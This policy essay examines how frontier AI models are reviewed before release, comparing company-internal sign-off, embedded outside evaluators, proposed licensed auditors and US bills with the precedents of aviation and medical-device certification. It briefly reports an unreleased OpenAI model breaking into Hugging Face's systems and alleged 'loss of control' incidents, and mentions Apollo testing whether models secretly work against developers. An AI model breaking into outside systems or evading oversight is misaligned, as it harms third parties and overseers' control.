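A government short of reviewers could rely on the AI companies, which employ most of the people who can test a frontier model, or on the few private evaluators. The companies already decide whether to release a model, except when officials step in, as they did in June 2026. A few outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though none of them can stop a release. Governments have used private reviewers for aircraft and medical devices for decades, and the arrangement went wrong when too few public officials supervised it.

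### Who signs off inside the companies

OpenAI staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads both, judges how much risk remains and advises on release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

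The advisory group's members therefore review models alongside their other work at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee, works mainly as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. The committee formally has the power to halt a release under a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Delaware's attorney general.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. OpenAI must write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the advisory group and on outside experts "as available and appropriate", so it can release a model without an outside opinion. As a precaution, however, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a danger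 threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

These arrangements are changing. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. It is also unclear who now does the assessments. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

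Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in 2024, gives the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer that October. Technical teams prepare the evidence, and the two executives share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members are outsiders without Anthropic shares, and some run other organisations. They can choose a majority of the board but cannot veto a particular model, so their influence works slowly, through the directors they appoint.

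Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework sends a model that nears a danger threshold to "appropriate" governance bodies within the company. One is the Responsibility and Safety Council, which DeepMind's chief operating officer and its head of responsibility co-chaired in 2025. Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led another council, on the risks of more general AI. Google's senior executives can overrule both, and the framework doesn't give any outsider that power.

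All three companies thus leave the final decision to busy people, but unlike the 1790 patent board, these people have large testing teams to prepare it. The bigger problem is that whoever approves the model is also responsible for the company's success. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over the Fermi reactor.

Some evidence suggests that internal review can delay a company's work. In August OpenAI paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber ability and after another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 "loss of control" incidents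 and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations. The Hugging Face incident also involved an unreleased model, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as its own employees. Six people have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The six work separately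 from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have worse terms. The company plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at that level.

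METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came three weeks later and was the first big test of the redaction rules. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

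Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, which is more than they usually learn from a company's own report. But they can't check the reasoning, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A government reviewer with the right to see the same files could at least have given a second interpretation. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier pilot with four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from stated exceptions.

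Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can limit their access or drop them, as the Associated Press points out. METR has acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with the companies shaped how it ran the pilot.

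Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a separate problem. Anthropic's rule, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this rule because it is funded by donations, though according to its website, companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

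The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case because a harsh evaluation of Anthropic's models could hurt the firm's own sales. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate the models, try to break their safeguards and assess their alignment. Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint group with Anthropic to sell services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

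Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Together, that is an average of at least $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISI's regular budget.

### What OpenAI's assessors can see

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms of the agreements at length.

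| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
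| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions.)

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

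Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that talking to employees helps evaluators find out what they have overlooked. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

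Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were more critical, arguing that the structure would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. They may have had a grievance, since the firings were reportedly over sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. But they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so they knew how such access worked in practice.

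As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They also don't decide on releases. A second assessment that Transluce plans for early 2027 would come closest, by looking at how test results affect release decisions. For now these are useful research projects on particular safety claims, but a company could complete all four and still release a model that its assessors had never examined.

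### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29 gives outside evaluators a formal role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes problems.

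The companies added dates to their commitments at a meeting on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for the controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

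The accord is entirely voluntary. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or set a common method for them, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly firm to do a narrow study. The accord does have the auditor report to someone other than the chief executive, which could matter if the directors are willing to act on bad news.

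### Auditing the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wants to make private evaluation a licensed profession. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026, he points out that California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they follow them. Companies also increasingly use their most powerful models internally to build the next ones, and a published document reveals little about that use. Ball therefore proposes that private auditors check whether companies keep to their frameworks and how they govern their internal use of AI.

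Ball has three reasons for preferring private auditors to a government agency. They could pay more than the civil service and buy computing power quickly. They would also be freer to invent new methods, such as continuous audits assisted by AI. Finally, foreign governments might trust a private body more than a US government agency, which could spare companies from repeating the audit in Europe. The first reason is the strongest, because CAISI has found it hard to recruit.

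The government would license the auditors, perhaps separate ones for cyber risks, biological risks and AI that improves itself. It could require large developers to get certified, or reward those that do with benefits such as protection from some lawsuits or the right to sell to federal agencies. Ball expects insurers and large corporate customers to shun uncertified companies either way.

Ball would audit the company rather than its models because models are hard to regulate. A company makes many of them. A capability that needs enormous computing power today will soon need much less, so any threshold based on the model goes out of date. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company before anyone considers releasing it. Future models might also change every day as they learn, with a different version for each user, leaving no finished product to review.

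These are good arguments for auditing companies, but models would still need to be tested. An audit could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without showing that the tests would have caught a new danger. At Anthropic's recent pace, a yearly audit would also have to cover about a dozen flagship releases. Ball would still let national security agencies test models for the threats they understand best, which would allow both kinds of review.

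Ball also raises the objection that the auditors would only check a company against rules it wrote for itself. Ball replies that no one yet knows how to write really good rules, that the companies are best placed to try, and that the auditors would learn enough to improve them. This is plausible, but until the rules improve, companies have a reason to keep their promises vague, since vague promises are easier to keep. Ball is affiliated with Fathom, a group that promotes such auditors, and was about to join OpenAI when writing the essay, though the essay presents the proposal as Ball's own.

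### Who would hire and pay the auditors?

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a similar scheme in their draft Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license and oversee private auditors called independent verification organisations. According to Transformer, large developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The representatives had not introduced the full bill, and its limits on state AI laws had cost it most Democrats' support.

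An Illinois law signed in July is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

Other proposals would have the industry jointly run a single body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick have all supported a version for frontier AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF). The body would examine models before release and monitor them afterwards. Under a version by another supporter, Mark Thomas, which WLF quotes, developers would have to join and pay for the body, and a government agency could direct it or veto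 its actions. Companies could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court.

The table compares the schemes. Ball doesn't specify who would pay, so that entry is based on the assumption that the company would, as companies usually do for accounting audits. The entries for the draft Act and Illinois are based on the same assumption.

| Scheme | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who can remove the reviewer |
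|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company |
| Ball's licensed auditors | The company, from a licensed list | Probably the company | The company; the government could withdraw a licence |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The company, from CAISI's licensed list | Probably the company | The company; CAISI could withdraw a licence |
| Illinois audits | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably the company |
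| FINRA-style body | The body hires its own examiners | All member companies | The body, under a government agency |

Of these options, only a FINRA-style body would prevent a company from simply replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one, as the steamboat inspections of 1852 did. But an AI version might have only five or six members, while FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and relies little on any one of them for its budget. If the AI companies also helped choose the body's leaders, they could steer the body that reviews them.

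WLF argues that a copy of FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional. Its lawyer Zac Morgan says FINRA itself is unlawful because it enforces federal law without officers properly appointed by the president or the Senate. WLF generally favours less regulation and was making this argument in court in 2026, but the legal risk is real. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A body that only tested models and sent its findings to an agency would face less legal risk than one that could block a release by itself.

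### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design but leaves much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. For decades it appointed individual engineers, who worked for the manufacturer but answered to the FAA for this part of their job. Under a system it created in 2005, a manufacturer can run its own approval unit and choose the members, while the FAA supervises the unit as a whole.

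The manufacturer divides the work into certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft. The FAA decides which plans to review itself. For the others, one group of the manufacturer's engineers designs the part, and members of the approval unit, whom the manufacturer also pays, check that it meets the rules and sign on the FAA's behalf.

Letting manufacturers' employees do certification work saves the government staff and money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. Manufacturers' employees also know the aircraft much better than an outsider could. Air travel became extremely safe while this system and earlier versions of it were in use, so delegation can work.

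Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. About 45 FAA staff supervised a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, or one for every 33.

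In 2020, a House committee that investigated the crashes reported that Boeing's own test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Several members of the approval unit knew about this but didn't tell the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the unit members who responded had noticed possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey suggests that many reviewers weren't comfortable disagreeing with their employer, though it doesn't prove that pressure caused the MCAS mistakes.

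Delegation explains only part of the failure. The FAA's own specialists decided how much training pilots would need, and in a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled them about MCAS. So full-time public reviewers also made a bad decision, because they lacked evidence that people inside the company had. This may be the best argument for giving evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. An evaluator working inside Boeing who could read messages and talk to engineers would have had a better chance of hearing about the ten seconds. This makes OpenAI's limits on both kinds of access look more serious.

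Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit. Members can contact the FAA directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the agency can't delegate certain critical safety assessments until it checks the assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also authorised money for more FAA engineers and specialists.

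The changes only partly helped. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer chances to interfere or retaliate. Managers could still do so through members' pay and layoff rankings. Some of this pressure will probably remain as long as the company employs the reviewer, and the same would be true of OpenAI's advisory group or Google DeepMind's councils.

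### Too few certifiers for Europe's medical devices

In the European Union, separate private firms review medical devices. Before selling most devices other than the simplest, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a commercial company that a national authority has approved for the work. The manufacturer can choose a notified body from anywhere in the EU, and pays it. The authority can suspend or withdraw the notified body's approval.

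The system failed with Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality controls. The body's inspectors announced their visits, so the company could hide the silicone before they arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after women around the world had received the implants.

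In 2017 the EU passed stricter rules for medical devices and for the notified bodies that certify them. These bodies now had to make unannounced visits, demand better clinical evidence and employ people with more medical knowledge. Each also had to reapply for approval, and experts from the European Commission and other countries joined the national authority in assessing it. The EU gave everyone three years to prepare, then added a fourth because of the pandemic.

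The EU had too few notified bodies to certify medical devices under its new rules. More than 50 had worked under the old rules, but only 20 had approval when the new ones took effect in May 2021. They also had more work, because every old certificate would eventually expire and some kinds of device needed one for the first time. By October 2022, manufacturers had applied for 8,120 new certificates and received 1,990. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and the European Commission expected only about 7,000 new ones by then.

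Manufacturers were partly to blame. Many applied late or sent incomplete files, and there were far fewer applications than expiring certificates. But even a manufacturer that did everything properly could wait 13 to 18 months. Doctors and hospitals warned that useful devices would disappear from the market.

So in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline from May 2024 to December 2027 for the riskiest devices and December 2028 for the others, as long as the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024. Devices that reviewers had approved under the weaker rules could stay on sale years longer than planned. In 2024 the EU also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests. By 2025, eight years after the law passed, about 50 notified bodies had approval.

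AI auditors would have far fewer clients. With only five or six large developers to audit, they wouldn't face a backlog of 23,000 certificates, especially if they examined companies instead of individual models. But few organisations can do the work, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Illinois allowed about a year and a half between signing its law and the start of audits, compared with four years in the EU. If there aren't enough competent auditors by the deadline, lawmakers will have to extend it, accept weak audits or punish companies that can't find an auditor.

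### How much public staff would private review still need?

Private review can add expertise and capacity. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI. The total of 12 is not far below the 16 reviewers in the earlier worked example for a government body, and no government had to secure a budget or compete for staff to get them. These reviewers see training data and internal records that outside testers usually don't, and they can start months before a release.

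But someone has to decide who is fit to audit, check the auditors' work and act on their findings. Ball's comparison with accounting supports this, because licences alone didn't keep accountants honest. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor's failures became public, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. By the early 2020s that board had roughly 900 staff.

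As a rough illustration, if five developers each had 12 outside auditors, the government would have 60 people to supervise. At the FAA's ratio for Boeing, that would take fewer than two officials, but oversight at that ratio failed. At one official for every five auditors, it would take 12, nearly as many as the government would need to review ten models a year itself. The second ratio is only a guess, but if it is about right, licensing private auditors might take almost as many officials as direct government review, while allowing far more testing.

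Those officials would need to be able to test models themselves, at least well enough to repeat an auditor's most important experiments. Otherwise they couldn't tell a careful audit from a lenient one until something went wrong. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders. One answer would be spot checks, in which CAISI retests a few models each year without announcing which, much as notified bodies now make unannounced visits.

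The government could also weaken the conflict of interest without employing the auditors. A licensing agency could charge each developer for the audit, assign the auditor and change the assignment every few years. The developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work or dismiss a strict one. No American company has yet voluntarily given up the power to dismiss its auditor.

Assigning auditors to developers only works if there are spare auditors. If two or three organisations did all the audits, suspending one for careless work could leave several developers without an auditor, and the licensing agency would be tempted to overlook the mistake. The agency would therefore need to help new auditors enter the field before it requires companies to use one.

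## Who should sit on the body, and who should have the final word?

Even a government that leaves most testing to private auditors needs some officials who can test a model themselves. Few people can do this, and many of them have worked at the companies whose models they would review. Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with most of these ties, but they work better for a panel than for a single director. The bills before Congress in 2026 differ on where to put the reviewers and whether anyone must act on their findings.

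### The skills a review needs

A review body needs permanent staff for the skills that every review uses, and can borrow most of the others.

| Skill | What it is for | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Building tests, running them and reading the logs | Permanent staff |
| Cybersecurity | Attacking simulated networks and judging how realistic they are | Permanent staff, with part-time network defenders to judge the results |
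| Biology and chemistry | Working out which kinds of help would matter to someone making a weapon | One or two permanent staff, with part-time specialists |
| Security engineering | Protecting unreleased models and test results from theft | Permanent staff |
| Law | Access agreements, deadlines, orders and appeals | One or two permanent staff |
| Public interest | Asking who bears the risk and who loses from a delay | Part-time members |

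Model evaluation is the hardest of these to bring in for just a few days. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was right, but the agent could have made a huge mistake along the way, so somebody has to review every step. No standard process exists for this yet.

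The body needs security engineers, who are easy to forget. Testers often work with versions of a model that have no safeguards, and a thief who stole a tester's login would have the same access. The body would also hold a list of the attacks that worked.

For biology, outside virologists can judge the findings, but a staff member has to turn their knowledge into tests for a model.

One reason to include public-interest members is that security officials may overlook other harms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Public-interest members would add little to a simulated break-in but would be more useful in deciding whether to delay a model that many people want.

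### Pay, hiring powers and clearances

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. In 2025 Anthropic typically advertised research engineer jobs at more than $300,000, plus shares that could add a great deal. AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000 at the top), including a large special allowance on top of normal civil service pay. An experienced engineer who joins either government therefore gives up at least a third of their salary, as well as the shares.

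Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, acknowledged the problem at a House hearing in July. He wants talented people to come for "tours of duty" and said this would take more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring rules and raise their pay limit to the Vice President's official rate, about $290,000 a year. Paying all 15 would cost at most $4.4 million a year. The earlier worked example required 16 reviewers for ten full reviews a year and 24 for 20 reviews, but CAISI could hire others at normal rates. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the 15-person cap but withdrew it because nobody yet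 knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Higher pay would narrow the gap without closing it. AISI has built a much larger staff than CAISI with salaries that are also far below the companies', so the work itself must attract some people. A two-year tour could end just as a reviewer becomes productive, since the FDA's new drug reviewers took about that long. People who come straight from a frontier company should learn faster because they already know how to run the models.

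Security clearances take up more of that time. A top-secret clearance can take half a year or more, and generally only citizens can get one, which excludes many AI researchers in the United States. Some reviewers still need clearances because the government's cyber tests are classified. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack both the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A body could let new staff start on unclassified tests while they wait for clearance.

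Detailees are quicker to bring in. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by up to two more, and may keep paying them. For-profit companies can't use the Act, so it mostly brings in academics and people from research institutes.

Lending staff can create conflicts of interest, because the lender may depend on a donor with a stake in AI. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, defended this kind of appointment in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff, and that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts this way. The article also reports that the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz had an Anthropic stake worth roughly $500 million,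 which he moved to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

### Why Collin Burns lasted four days

In April 2026 CAISI briefly had a director, Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Commerce Department said Burns was still going through the joining process when it chose someone else. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Both accounts could be true, since the department didn't say why it had changed its mind. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

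His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he knew how to manage government research and had no obvious tie to a company under review. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned after three months, so choosing someone from outside the industry didn't give the centre stable leadership either.

Past work at a frontier company doesn't have to disqualify a reviewer. CAISI kept Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, as head of AI safety, and Britain's AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. The White House could reasonably have worried that Burns would favour former colleagues or hope to return to them, even though he had given up his Anthropic shares. A rule could have kept him away from Anthropic's models for a time, but there is no report that anyone tried this. No conflict rule would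 have helped him, though, if the real objection was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

### Conflict rules that leave someone to hire

Divestment is the most basic remedy. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, and officials who sell shares to comply can often postpone the tax. A rule for AI reviewers should cover shares in every large developer, because holding back one company's model helps its rivals. Recruits can lose a huge amount of money, because they forfeit shares that haven't yet vested.

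Federal ethics rules normally require new employees to recuse themselves, or step aside, for one year from matters involving a former employer. A tester can do this because someone else on the team can take over. It would have been nearly impossible for Burns as director, because Anthropic and OpenAI released nine of the ten flagship models that the three leading developers put out between April and September 2026. A director recused from both companies could have reviewed only one of the ten.

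A cooling-off period can also apply when reviewers leave. Without one, a reviewer might go easy on a company that could soon offer them a job. But a two-year tour followed by a two-year ban on working for any AI company would cost an engineer four years of industry pay, and few would accept. A narrower rule would let former reviewers do technical work for a company but bar them from dealing with the review body on its behalf.

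Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The body could publish who worked on each review, where they had worked before and which waivers they received, much as the FDA publishes waivers for its advisers. Outsiders could then check whether former employees of a company tend to clear its models, though disclosure wouldn't make anyone less biased.

Divestment and disclosure rules could therefore apply to everyone, and testers could also be recused for a year. The head of the body is a harder case, and one possible solution is to appoint several heads.

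### One director, a commission or a group of officials

The table compares the usual forms of leadership.

| | Speed | Expertise | Continuity | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single director | Fast | Limited to one person's field | Poor if the director is easy to dismiss | Weak |
| Commission with staggered terms | Slower, and stops without a quorum | Can combine several fields | Good if someone fills the vacancies | Stronger |
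| Group of senior officials | Fast in a crisis, slow with routine cases | Little about AI | Changes with the administration | Weak, since lobbyists and the president can reach them directly |

CAISI had three heads in 2026, which shows how fragile the first arrangement can be. The House bill would give the centre a basis in law for five years, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. It would, however, give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Such access might have helped in June, when CAISI's test results barely featured in the argument over Mythos and Fable.

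ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, recommends a commission. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them. Their terms would end in different years, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. This is roughly how the Securities and Exchange Commission works. A president would normally need several years to replace the leadership, and a company would have to persuade several people instead of one. If two of five members had recently worked for the developer, the other three could still decide.

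Vacancies can also leave a commission unable to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022. Staggered terms offer less protection if a president ignores them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions before their terms ended, including one of the NRC's five commissioners.

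A group of ministers or senior officials has the most authority, but its members rarely know much about AI or stay long. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes one such group in June. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had not usually dealt with AI policy. David Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year, and fellow adviser Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were at odds.

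Such a group can work better with a staff and a deadline. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Career officials in several departments study each deal. The committee has 45 days for a first review and normally 45 more for an investigation. The president then has 15 days to decide. ControlAI mentions a similar body as an alternative to its commission.

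For AI, the best compromise might be a full-time director who runs the testing and a small commission that decides only the disputed cases. Commissioners could vote in writing within a day or two, so most reviews wouldn't have to wait for a meeting.

### A standards agency, a security agency or a new regulator?

CAISI sits in NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards. Companies are used to working with NIST and don't fear it, because it can't punish them. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Kratsios wants CAISI to concentrate on standards, which he calls NIST's strength. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers see a conflict between that job and safety, and have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War department. The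 House bill allows, but doesn't require, a study of moving CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce.

A security agency would have cleared staff and knowledge of real attacks. The NSA already decides which models count as covered under the June order. But ControlAI recommends against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on how they handle information about Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. An agency that conducts cyberattacks might also want a dangerous model for itself. And if it kept most of its findings secret, the public would have even less information than it does now.

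In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed putting a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. The department has nuclear weapons expertise and some of the world's fastest computers, but it also wants AI for its own research, so it would have a conflict of interest.

A separate regulator would have no duty to promote the industry. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s to separate regulation from promotion, after years of disputes like the one over the Fermi reactor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her outline for a National AI Charter Authority, funded by fees from the companies it chartered. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*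 (2026) describes a progressive plan for a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Either agency would need new offices, leaders and rules before it could review anything, and would compete with CAISI for the same few testers.

Moving CAISI now would probably do more harm than good, since the center could lose some of its small staff and wouldn't gain any testers. Congress could instead leave the testing where it is and give the decision to someone outside the part of government that promotes the industry.

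### The bills in Congress

Most of the serious bills would keep the reviewers in the Commerce Department but give someone the power to stop a model.

| Bill | Who tests | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | Nobody | House Science Committee approved it in June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Introduced in July; revised outline in November |
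| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | No testing body | Homeland Security | In committee since July |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | Introduced on November 10 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Draft for discussion |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private verifiers | New regulator in Commerce, by refusing a licence | Introduced on December 3 |

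H.R. 9363 has come furthest. It would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice its current budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that sum, and according to Transformer, House rules kept the committee from going above $20 million. At the earlier estimate of $250,000 each, the 24 reviewers needed for 20 full reviews a year would cost $6 million. But the budget would also have to cover computing, assessing foreign models, supporting standards and tracking international competition.

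Under the bill, no government could regulate a company's related activities using information the company gives CAISI. This limit would encourage companies to cooperate, but it might also stop officials from acting on a danger that a test had revealed. It is unclear from the text whether the limit also covers CAISI's own conclusions.

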